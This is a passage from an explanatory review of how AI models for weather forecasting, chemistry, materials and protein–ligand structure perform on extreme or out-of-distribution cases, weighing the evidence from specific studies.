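An ensemble would not have given a warning either. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran each version's five networks from 51 slightly different starting states. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the version trained on all the data reached Category 5 pressures. In every forecast from the version trained without the strong storms, Lee weakened at first and stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. When the researchers started this second version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it also predicted weakening.

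The reduced data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, because storms in the middle latitudes often reach them, but these storms did not help the model. In a summary for mathematicians, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that low pressure is closely linked to high wind in the tropics but much less so further north and south. The training data included the pressure values but not the combination of pressure, wind and heating that makes a Category 5 cyclone. Strong cyclones from another tropical basin do have that combination, which probably explains the partial success in the last row. That success was uneven, since the version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the full version on only 3 of the 13 test storms there.

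The researchers also checked a physical law. In a cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the pressure force towards the centre approximately balances the forces that arise from rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The model's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not its training data included strong storms. Since the full version forecast strong storms fairly well anyway, the broken balance can't by itself explain why the reduced version failed.

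This is strong evidence about FourCastNet and cyclones, because Sun and colleagues controlled exactly what was in the model's training data. They expect other AI models to behave similarly because those models learn in similar ways. Testing that would require retraining those models, including the probabilistic ones, which takes a lot of computation.

### Dubai and learning from other regions

A storm in April 2024 provided a natural test of AI models on rainfall beyond the range of their training data. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, the average over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the models' training data was 33 mm.

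Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, predicted more than 50 mm of rain for the Dubai storm five days ahead. FuXi predicted about 25 mm. The researchers consider two explanations for the successes. A model may extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai to a stronger one, or it may use what they call translocation, learning from storms elsewhere that had similar dynamics and at least as much rain. The training data contained many such storms between 20°N and 50°N.

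To decide between the two, they continued GraphCast's training on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours in every similar storm outside the Dubai area and left Dubai's own history unchanged. If the model had been extrapolating from local storms, the cap should have made no difference. But the forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted winds and pressures correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

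The experiment shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on rainfall in other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the researchers capped the rain instead of removing the storms. The altered data showed powerful storms bringing only 30 mm, and the model may have learned this false rule. A model that had never seen those storms might have predicted more rain. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without them would be a cleaner test, but the researchers judged it too expensive.

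They also examined the five heaviest rainstorms of the same type in 2020–2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm, yet its five-day forecasts for these five peaked at 30 to 60 mm. A model that underestimates extremes inside its training range is unlikely to extrapolate well beyond it. Part of the shortfall comes from spectral bias, since heavy rain is concentrated in small areas. The scoring makes this worse, because a forecast that puts a downpour 50 km from its true position is penalised both where it predicted rain and where the rain fell, so a smoothed forecast scores better. FuXi's forecast for Dubai shows this effect. It rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, and the storm's rarity alone can't explain that increase.

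Two announcements about this group's work are compatible, though they seem to contradict each other. In April 2026 GlobeNewswire's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (2026) publicised the failure on unseen cyclones. In October the University of Chicago announced the Dubai study with Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, whose headline continues "by Learning from Other Regions". The Dubai rainfall was unprecedented only locally, whereas the retrained FourCastNet's training data included no strong tropical cyclones from anywhere. The Dubai result also gives no reason to prefer AI models to physical ones, because ECMWF's physical model forecast the storm well too and the study did not compare them.

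### Record temperatures and winds

Single storms may be unrepresentative, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind over land outside Antarctica broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The cases are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells, but they cover many climates and all seasons.

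Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three AI models, including Pangu-Weather, had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at nearly every forecast length, most clearly in short forecasts. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, as if softly capped near the old record. HRES had a much smaller bias. The pattern was the same in 2018.

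The AI models also tended to miss the same records. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because they share training data. If so, agreement between several of them would be little reason to trust their forecasts.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

A test restricted to days that turned out to be extreme can reward a bad forecaster, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a city's record high is 38 °C and, given everything anyone can know today, its high in five days is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C. The table compares four ways of forecasting many such days.

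| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Typical error, record days | Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 35 °C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| One random but realistic outcome, 30 °C or 40 °C | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.50 |
| Always 40 °C | 7.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A 50% chance of each | – | – | 0.25 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error. A forecast of 40 °C every day looks perfect if it is judged only on record days, but it is useless. The Brier score covers all days. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of a record and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability.

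Zhang and colleagues took several precautions against this problem. They reported errors over all weather as well as on records. They measured both precision (the share of predicted records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that the model predicted), which helps identify a model that predicts too many records. They also compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, thus selecting cases by forecast rather than by outcome. HRES did better on precision and recall and on the jointly forecast records, though the latter were far fewer and excluded those that GraphCast missed.

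These precautions don't fully explain the growing errors. If the observed temperature is far above normal, the part of the departure that no forecast could have predicted was probably also positive. An ideal forecast with normally distributed errors therefore falls short, on average, by the observed departure multiplied by the unpredictable share of the variance. With a typical error of 1.5 K and a typical departure of 4 K, that share is 1.5²/4², or 0.14, so the shortfall grows by 0.14 K for every extra degree of departure. Since even an ideal forecast would show some growth, the better evidence is that the errors grew much faster for the AI models than for HRES.

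### A forecast of the mean

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that even this comparison is unfair. Developers train deterministic AI models to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. In the example above, the mean is 35 °C, which does not break the record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can reach 40 °C. According to Wessel and colleagues, AI models understate extremes because of this training objective, which need not mean that they fail to extrapolate.

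The argument explains why deterministic AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on them. In the example, the single realistic outcome is no closer to the truth on record days than the mean is, and its typical error is larger, so HRES must have some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues' own results support this. On record days, HRES was above the mean of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of cases, whereas a run chosen at random from a well-calibrated ensemble would be above the mean about half the time. HRES's finer grid may have contributed, and so may the fact that its forecasts were judged against an analysis produced by the same model.

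Zhang and colleagues' precision and recall test also partly addresses the objection. They added a multiple of the forecast's standard deviation to every forecast and varied that multiple, so that a model with muted forecasts could predict more records. At the same recall, HRES was still more precise than GraphCast. However, Wessel and colleagues cite work by Gneiting and colleagues and by Biegert and colleagues, who found that deterministic AI forecasts contain more information about extremes than physical ones after an optimal statistical adjustment. The evidence on deterministic models is therefore mixed, and at least some of the gap Zhang and colleagues measured comes from comparing two kinds of forecast.

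### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Wessel and colleagues avoided the difficulty by comparing probabilistic forecasts. They tested WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast against the IFS ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. A heat record again meant a value above the 1979–2017 maximum for the place, month and time of day. They also included the IFS ensemble with a simple statistical correction, which adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread in each grid cell according to its errors in 2018 and 2019.

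| Ensemble | Records above every member | Actual records per forecast record | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| IFS with correction | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast, operational | 11–21% | About 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | About 0.97 | 24% |

The first column is the most striking, but it counts only days on which a record occurred, so it has the same weakness as the other tests that select by outcome. The simple correction also brings the physical ensemble down to the same level as WeatherNext 2. Most of the missed records therefore seem to come from the ensemble being too cool and too narrowly spread near the ground, which past errors can reveal, and the large gap is not evidence that the AI model represents extreme heat better. However, the corrected ensemble predicts about 39% more records than occur. The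 Brier score penalises both missed records and false alarms, and the AI models still have a clear lead on it.

The ranking depends partly on which dataset counts as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast. It contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. In 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the IFS ensemble when tested against ERA5 but did worst of all the models against HRES-fc0. Each AI model had learned the peculiarities of its own training data, especially in mountains.

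Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check, although both datasets make some use of them. At the stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. Between 50% and 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI models' ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS ensemble. The AI models still did better, but by much less than in the table. Some records were hotter than every member because a forecast for a whole grid cell can't reproduce the temperature at a single point.

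The two studies are compatible. A forecaster in 2022 would have had better probabilities of record heat from the AI ensembles than from the physical ensemble, even though HRES had smaller errors than deterministic AI models on the records of 2020. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since made its ensemble's grid finer. They also say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. According to Physics World (2026), Zhang and Engelke are testing probabilistic models and suspect they will find such limits.

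### Better tracks, weak winds

Cyclones show why an overall verdict on "extremes" can mislead. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared probabilistic AI models with the IFS ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. For each storm, they turned the ensemble members' predicted positions into a map of probability density, then measured the density at the storm's actual position. FGN gave a higher density than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN's average log score was 0.93 better, corresponding to about 2.5 times the density.

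The 41 storms were the ones, out of 53, that every model's ensemble represented well enough to score, and the score excludes members in which the storm is missing. This probably doesn't explain the AI models' lead, because on average the storm was missing from more of the IFS members than of the AI members.

FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak cyclone winds in short and medium-length forecasts, while the IFS ensemble's average bias stayed within 10%. Both AI models were first trained on ERA5, in which cyclone winds are too weak, and later training on operational analyses did not remove the bias.

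The better tracks are consistent with the retraining experiment. A cyclone's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, and the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones also predicted tracks about as well as the full version. A model's track score therefore can't show whether it would predict a storm of unprecedented strength. Emergency planners need forecasts of both a storm's track and its strength, and at present might reasonably take them from different models.

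### Was the record outside the training data?

Zhang and colleagues treat a case as out-of-distribution if at least one variable lies beyond its training range for that place and month. The rule is easy to apply to a huge dataset, but it doesn't identify cases outside the support of the training distribution.

The highest value in a finite record is usually below the highest value that the same climate can produce. In an unchanging climate, any calendar month has a 1 in 40 chance of beating its maximum from the 39 years 1979 to 2017. The Dubai storm may have exceeded past records in this way. Khaberni's *قبل وقوعها بـ8 أيام.. الذكاء الاصطناعي توقع أمطار دبي الاستثنائية*, an Arabic news report, quotes Sun's very uncertain estimate that such an event occurs about once in 154 years. If that estimate is right, a 40-year record has a 77% chance of missing such an event even in an unchanging climate.

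A temperature that is unprecedented for one town in March may also be common in the next valley or in April. An AI weather model applies much of what it learns to the whole globe, so it may already have been trained on similar temperatures. Its input is also the state of the atmosphere days earlier, which may be unremarkable even if a record follows.

The rule can also miss unfamiliar cases. During the Dubai storm, the northward wind and the humidity each had precedents in the region, but together they carried more moisture north than in any training example from there. The mid-latitude storms in the FourCastNet experiment were also unfamiliar combinations, even though the values of one variable were familiar.

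The training years matter as well, because a model may have seen later extremes than the baseline includes.

| Test | Training data | Were the test cases beyond it? |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet without strong cyclones, 2018–2023 | ERA5 for 1979–2015, strong cyclones removed | Yes, for tropical cyclones |
| GraphCast and AIFS on Dubai, 2024 | ERA5, ending by 2021 | Beyond local rainfall, but not beyond similar storms elsewhere |
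| Pangu-Weather and FuXi on the records of 2020 | ERA5 for 1979–2017 | Beyond the local record |
| GraphCast on the records of 2020 | ERA5 for 1979–2019 | Not always, since 2018 or 2019 may have been more extreme |
| Operational GraphCast on the records of 2020 | Also operational analyses for 2016–2021 | No, the training data included the test year |
| WeatherNext 2 and operational GenCast on the heat records of 2022 | ERA5, then more recent operational analyses | Beyond the 1979–2017 record, but perhaps not beyond later training years |
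| FGN and operational GenCast on the cyclones of 2025 | The same | New storms, but not necessarily unprecedented ones |

The extra years should have helped GraphCast, so they strengthen the finding that HRES did better. But they make the success of WeatherNext 2 and GenCast weaker evidence of extrapolation. To test extrapolation fairly, researchers would have to recompute the records up to each model's last training year and, as Chalumeau and colleagues did, choose a later year for testing. Even then, only retraining without the relevant events can show whether a model's success depended on them.

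### Simulated extremes as training data

If AI models learn about extremes from examples, physical simulations can supply more examples. According to the April 2026 press release, as few as five simulated extreme events can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of gray swans. This is encouraging, but a press release is weaker evidence than a published experiment.

Simulating the rarest events takes a great deal of computation. To estimate how often a once-in-a-thousand-years heatwave occurs, scientists need at least 10,000 simulated years. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduce this by concentrating the computation on promising simulations:

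1. Start 400 simulations of a summer with a physical climate model.
2. At regular intervals, use a fast AI model to forecast how hot each simulation will become by the target date.
3. Copy the simulations that are heading for extreme heat and stop some of the others.
4. Reduce the statistical weight of the copies to compensate. If one simulation becomes four, for example, each counts for a quarter as much.
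5. Continue to the target date and add up the weights of the simulations that produced a heatwave.

In tests on France and the US Midwest, 400 simulations with copying gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. Without copying, the same number gave accurate estimates only for heatwaves expected about once in 50 years or more often. The researchers also ran the AI model alone 50,000 times, and it gave the wrong frequencies even for events expected every few decades.

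The AI model was therefore too inaccurate to replace the physical one but accurate enough to guide it. As with a learned preconditioner, the AI model's errors mainly affect speed, because the physical model generates every heatwave and the weights correct for the selection. Lancelin and colleagues propose using the resulting heatwaves to train AI models. Their test used a relatively simple climate model, and they don't claim that its heatwaves occur as often as real ones.

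A generative model can also produce extremes without a physical simulator. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained one on ten years of hourly rainfall data from southeast Texas. They withheld the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the first hours of each withheld storm, and it generated 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and peak.

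This task was easier than the extrapolation that FourCastNet failed to achieve, although the two look similar. The researchers instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model must predict from the weather whether one is coming. Tsao and colleagues therefore recommend using the generated storms as scenarios for testing flood defences, not as extra years of observations.

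Simulated extremes contain the errors of the simulator that produced them. If a climate model's cyclones are too weak, a forecasting model trained on them may also learn to forecast cyclones that are too weak, and testing it on more storms from the same simulator would not reveal the problem. Developers who add simulated events should therefore test on observed extremes that they kept out of training. They should also test on ordinary days, because a model trained on many simulated extremes may forecast extremes that don't occur.

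## Judging the evidence for molecules, materials and proteins

Unprecedented conditions arise only occasionally in weather forecasting, but chemists who screen for new compounds deliberately look for one that is better than every known compound or has a different structure. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats molecular discovery as an inherently out-of-distribution problem.

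A molecule can differ from the training data in its properties, its structure or both. Familiar parts can combine to give a molecule a record-breaking property, and a molecule with an unfamiliar part can have ordinary properties. A model may predict accurately under one kind of shift and fail under the other, so each needs its own test.

### Property values beyond the training range

BOOM tests how well models predict extreme values of ten properties of small molecules, such as density and heat capacity. The values come from quantum-mechanical calculations. For each property, Antoniuk and colleagues held out the roughly 10% of molecules with the rarest values, which mostly lie at the two ends of the range. They also held out a random sample of the other molecules as an in-distribution test.

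None of the 15 models tested did well on all ten properties. Even the best had an average error three times as large on the extreme molecules as on ordinary ones. The table gives average errors for two properties, in each dataset's own units. The gap is the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron states.

| What the models receive | Density, ordinary | Density, extreme | Gap, ordinary | Gap, extreme |
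|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms in three dimensions | 0.0121 | 0.0247 | 0.0042 | 0.0238 |
| A graph of atoms and bonds | 0.0092 | 0.0551 | 0.0058 | 0.0267 |
| A text formula | 0.0163 | 0.1173 | 0.0103 | 0.0315 |

Three-dimensional inputs help a great deal with density, where the error only doubles. No model extrapolated well on the gap or on three other properties that depend on the electrons, perhaps because none of the inputs describes the electrons explicitly. The degradation factor is again misleading for the gap, because the text models have the smallest factor, about 3, but the largest errors.

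Most of the poor models placed the extreme molecules near the top or bottom of the range, but their predictions levelled off at the edge of the training values, much as the AI weather forecasts did for record heat. Calculated properties contain almost no noise, so unpredictability explains much less of the shortfall here than in weather forecasting.

Pretraining three chemical foundation models on large collections of text formulas cut their error on ordinary molecules by 12% to 35% but made no significant difference on extreme ones. Pretraining a smaller network on a different property did help if that property was strongly correlated with the one being predicted. However, that pretraining used every molecule, including those held out later, so the network had already learned which of them were extreme in a closely related property.

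Antoniuk and colleagues reduced the same small network's error on extreme densities by 60% by tuning its settings. The 60% figure is probably too optimistic, because they chose the settings based on the error on the extreme test molecules. There is better evidence for adding up to 5,000 extreme molecules to the training data, which lowered the error on other extreme molecules for seven of the eight properties they tried.

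### New elements and crystal structures

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on kinds of crystal missing from their training data. The models predict a crystal's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. Crystals with lower formation energy tend to be more stable. For each test, the researchers left out every material that contained a given element, contained an element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or had a given crystal symmetry. They trained the models on the rest and tested them on the materials they had left out. They ran more than 700 of these tests across three databases, the largest holding about a million materials.

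Most of the tests were easy. The researchers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. In one database, a graph network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and simple boosted decision trees did so for 68%. Tests on new symmetries were even easier, because a slight distortion can move a crystal into another symmetry class while leaving it almost unchanged.

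To find out why, Li and colleagues projected the features that ALIGNN computes for each material onto a plane and measured how densely the training materials covered the area around each test material. When they left magnesium out of the training data, 76% of the magnesium compounds still fell in well-covered areas. ALIGNN describes an element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, and other elements have values similar to magnesium's. When they left out oxygen, 87% of its compounds fell outside the covered areas, and R² for those was close to zero. Hydrogen and fluorine compounds were also hard to predict.

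Testing a model on materials with five or more elements, after training it on simpler ones, mainly measures interpolation. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the test materials lay in areas well covered by the training data. Other researchers had considered this test difficult and presented accurate predictions on it as an emergent ability of large models.

The boundary of the covered area depends on a two-dimensional projection and a chosen threshold, and errors on individual materials are only loosely related to the density. The features a network learns can also make an unfamiliar case look familiar, but the researchers got a similar result with fixed descriptors instead of learned features. In that test, 93% of the materials containing elements from the fifth row of the periodic table lay in covered areas.

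More training data helped on the easy tests, but on the hard ones it helped little or even made predictions worse. As the number of hydrogen-free training materials rose from ten thousand to a million, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. This is a reason to be cautious about scale, but not a reason to avoid collecting data in general, since none of the extra materials contained hydrogen. BOOM's extra molecules came from the region that had been missing from the training data, and they did help.

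### Energies, forces and stable simulations

Chemists also want to know how atoms move. A machine-learned force field replaces the quantum-mechanical calculation of an arrangement's energy E and of the force on each atom, which is

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the position of atom i. Training typically minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors in the energy and the forces. A simulation program uses the forces to move every atom for a tiny time step, asks the model for new forces and repeats this, often millions of times.

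A small energy error can come with a large force error. Suppose the predicted energy has a ripple with an amplitude of 1 meV that repeats every 0.1 Å as an atom moves. The slope of this ripple, and so the force error, reaches 63 meV/Å. Force errors build up over the simulation, as errors do in any forecast that uses its own output as input. If the simulation becomes unstable, bonds stretch to impossible lengths.

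Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, examined four of the largest open models of the time, two of them trained on more than 100 million structures. They looked at three kinds of shift: different elements or numbers of atoms, stronger or weaker forces, and a different pattern of links, which the model draws between nearby atoms. Force errors were 2 to 10 times as large on shifted cases.

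A case counted as shifted if it was more than one standard deviation from the training average on any of these measures. If the training data followed a bell curve, about a third of it would also count as shifted, so accuracy falls well within the range of the training data. Some of the increase in error for strong forces arises because the same percentage error is a larger absolute error when the force is larger. But one of the models, MACE-OFF, also did worse when the forces were unusually weak.

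Kreiman and Krishnapriyan propose two remedies that need no quantum calculations for the new molecule. One changes the distance within which the model links atoms, so that the pattern of links is more like those in the training data. The other, a form of test-time adaptation, adjusts the network's early layers until they reproduce the energies and forces that a quick, approximate method gives for the new molecule. The network must first have learned its features from that approximate method, or the adjustment may not carry over to the accurate predictions.

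On 10,000 new molecules, changing the links lowered MACE-OFF's force error from 26.8 to 26.0 meV/Å, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. Adaptation lowered the error of another network, GemNet-T, from 22.9 to 19.9, which closed about 30% of the gap to its in-distribution error of 12.9. Reaching 12.9 by fine-tuning GemNet-T alone took half of the new dataset, but fine-tuning it after adaptation took only 5%.

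Adaptation made a more visible difference in simulations. The researchers trained a related network on three molecules (aspirin, benzene and uracil) and used it to simulate toluene and naphthalene. The simulations were unstable even with time steps 5,000 times shorter. After adaptation, they remained stable and gave realistic distances between atoms. The check on distances matters because a stable simulation can still be wrong.

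### Proteins and the molecules that bind to them

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict a protein's structure together with the position of the small molecule bound to it, called the ligand. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, using a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 experimental structures released after September 2021, when the models' training data end.

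For each structure, the researchers found the most similar one in the training data. The similarity score is the share of the pocket that the two structures have in common, multiplied by the overlap between their ligands' shapes and chemical features. A prediction counts as successful if the ligand's atoms are typically within 2 Å of their true positions and its contacts with the protein are mostly right.

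All four models succeeded less often as the similarity fell. A test set chosen by date alone would largely hide this decline, because most new structures resemble old ones. Three-quarters of the ligands in the benchmark score above 50 out of 100 for similarity, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an older and widely used benchmark.

Škrinjar and colleagues ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the unfamiliar complexes are just harder. They gave a physics-based docking program the true shape of each protein and let it place the ligand, and its success rate was about the same at every level of similarity. This doesn't show that docking is the better method, because nobody has the true shape in a real project. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the closest training structure, with small adjustments. Where similarity was high, this did almost as well as AlphaFold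 3, although they needed the true answer to pick the closest structure.

Another model, Boltz-2, was trained on over 25,000 more structures than its predecessor. More of the test complexes therefore had a close match in the training data, but at any given level of similarity Boltz-2 did no better than the earlier model.

*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) compared AlphaFold 3, from 2024, with three models from 2026. The last column covers the 90 ligands in the least similar group of Runs N' Poses, which have similarity scores below 20.

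| Model | Success on a general benchmark | Success on the least similar group |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix-v1 | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% |

Two of the newer models slightly outperform AlphaFold 3 on the general benchmark, but none does so on unfamiliar complexes. With only 90 ligands, the 95% interval for AlphaFold 3 is about 20% to 38%, so the ranking in the last column is uncertain. Jang and colleagues also combined the internal representations of all four models, which improved most results on other benchmarks but only matched AlphaFold 3 here.

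Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in February that its drug-design engine, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least similar group. The trade publication Clinlabint gives the success rates as 50% and 23.3%. AlphaFold 3's rate was 28.9% in the evaluation above, so the two evaluations must have used different test cases or settings, and IsoDDE's 50% can't be added to the table. The result does show that the other models' poor performance is not a fixed limit. IsoDDE is proprietary, and according to Scientific American the developers of open tools can only guess how it works. They therefore don't know whether to invest in more data, a different architecture or more physics.

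### Altering the binding site

If a model has learned why a ligand binds, its prediction should change when the reasons for binding disappear. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the molecule ATP. They altered every amino acid that touches ATP in three ways:

- **Removal.** They replaced each one with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which takes away nearly all the attractions that held ATP in place.
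- **Packing.** They replaced each one with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket.
- **Inversion.** They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different properties.

After removal, all four models still put ATP in or near its old position. After packing, two kept it entirely inside the pocket and the other two moved it only partly away. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but three of the four models did much the same with a protein and inhibitor that were not in the training data.

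The researchers then repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. More than half of the ligands that the model had placed correctly stayed where they were. Its confidence score was little help in detecting this. Among predictions with a score above 80, 78% had the ligand in its true position for the real protein, and 42% to 52% still had it there after the changes.

Masters and colleagues inferred from chemistry that the ligands would no longer bind, but did not make the altered proteins to check. A co-folding model also has to put the ligand somewhere, so in the removal test the empty pocket is a defensible guess. The packing test is better evidence because it leaves no room for the ligand in the pocket. The models do take some account of chemistry. When the researchers gradually removed a sugar's ability to form hydrogen bonds, one model moved it out of the pocket at the first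 change, two moved it away gradually, and one hardly reacted.

### Agreement as a warning sign

Repeating the prediction may give a better warning of error than the confidence score does. Co-folding models start from random noise, so each run can give a different structure. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, analysed 25 predictions per complex from each of seven models. Choosing the prediction with the highest confidence gave a success rate of 60.4%, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. The gap was small partly because in about three-quarters of cases all 25 predictions were right or all were wrong.

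Their alternative measures how closely the predictions agree. For each of the N predictions, it takes the distances δ to the three most similar others, and counts any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å:

score = 1 − (1/3N) Σ min(δ, 2)/2.

If every prediction is 0.4 Å from its three nearest neighbours, the score is 0.8. If 10 of the 25 have no neighbour within 2 Å, the score falls to 0.48. The score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for the confidence score. It also did better than similarity to the training data did.

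As in an ensemble, predictions can agree and still be wrong. A model that has memorised a position may return it every time, and would probably do so for many of the altered pockets. Most complexes in the benchmark also resemble the training data, so the average AUC is weaker evidence about those that don't.

### What a screening campaign needs from a model

In a screening campaign, chemists mainly need the good candidates ranked near the top, and average error measures that poorly. Suppose they can test only two of six compounds, and higher values are better. Both models below are wrong by exactly 2 on every compound.

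| Compound | True value | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Model 1 ranks A and B, the two best compounds, highest. Model 2 ranks C and D highest, so the chemists using it miss both A and B.

Model 2 ranks A, B, E and F correctly among themselves, and does the same for C and D, but it underrates the first family and overrates the second. Something similar could happen with the materials that Li and colleagues left out. ALIGNN overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values, at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. It could therefore help rank oxygen compounds among themselves. In a mixed list, however, they would look less stable than they are and could rank below worse candidates. Chemists can rank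 each family separately, or measure a few members of each and correct the bias.

Because predictions level off in BOOM, chemists who ask for every molecule predicted to beat the best known one may get an empty list. Taking the top few hundred predictions is safer, because the extreme molecules still tend to rank near the top, even if their order there is unreliable.

Lower accuracy in tests doesn't always make a screen for new ligands less productive. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* recounts that protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2 gave less accurate ligand positions than experimental structures did in tests on known complexes. But when researchers screened for new ligands with each kind of structure, they found ligands similar in number and quality.

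Follow-up tests make an imperfect ranking usable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, and the model places 60 of these in its top 500. Experiments or quantum calculations on the 500 confirm the 60 and reject the other 440. The success rate is 12%, compared with 1% for candidates picked at random, and the false positives waste only time and money. The 40 good candidates further down the list are missed because nobody tests them.

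Missed candidates are also hard to count. If 40 of the 9,500 rejected compounds are good and the chemists test 200 of the rejects at random, there is a 43% chance that they find none of the 40. A more practical test is to keep some known good compounds out of training, including a few from unusual chemical families, and see how many the model ranks in the top 500. If it consistently misses the unusual ones, the chemists should reserve part of the follow-up budget for those families, whatever the model predicts.

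## Deciding how far to trust a model in science

Chemists who test a model's top 500 candidates don't need to trust the model much, because the experiments show which candidates are good. A town that plans its flood defences around a rainfall projection can't test the projection first, so it needs a reason to trust the model.

### The case for reliability, premise by premise

The case that a scientific model can be made reliable for a given use has five premises:

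1. The developers can state the conditions of use.
2. They can measure the model's errors within those conditions.
3. Physics supplies checks that do not depend on the training data.
4. Users can detect cases that fall outside the stated conditions.
5. A fallback, such as a solver or an experiment, exists for cases that fall outside the conditions or fail a check.

If all five hold, users get either an answer with a known error, or a warning and another way to find the answer. The rod's quadratic curve easily meets all five. Its range and largest error are known, the heat equation rules out a peak that rises with k, anyone can see that 7.5 is out of range, and a solver can handle that case.

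The conclusion depends on every premise. If nobody has stated the conditions, nobody knows which cases belong in the test. If nobody has measured the errors, a prediction that comes without a warning could still be wrong by any amount. Without detection, users would treat the prediction at k = 7.5 like the one at k = 3. Without a fallback, they would know they had no reliable answer but might have to act anyway. Physical checks are the easiest to do without, provided users care only about the average error and their cases really do resemble the test cases. But a measured error summarises many cases, so only a check on each prediction can catch the rare one that is far worse than the rest.

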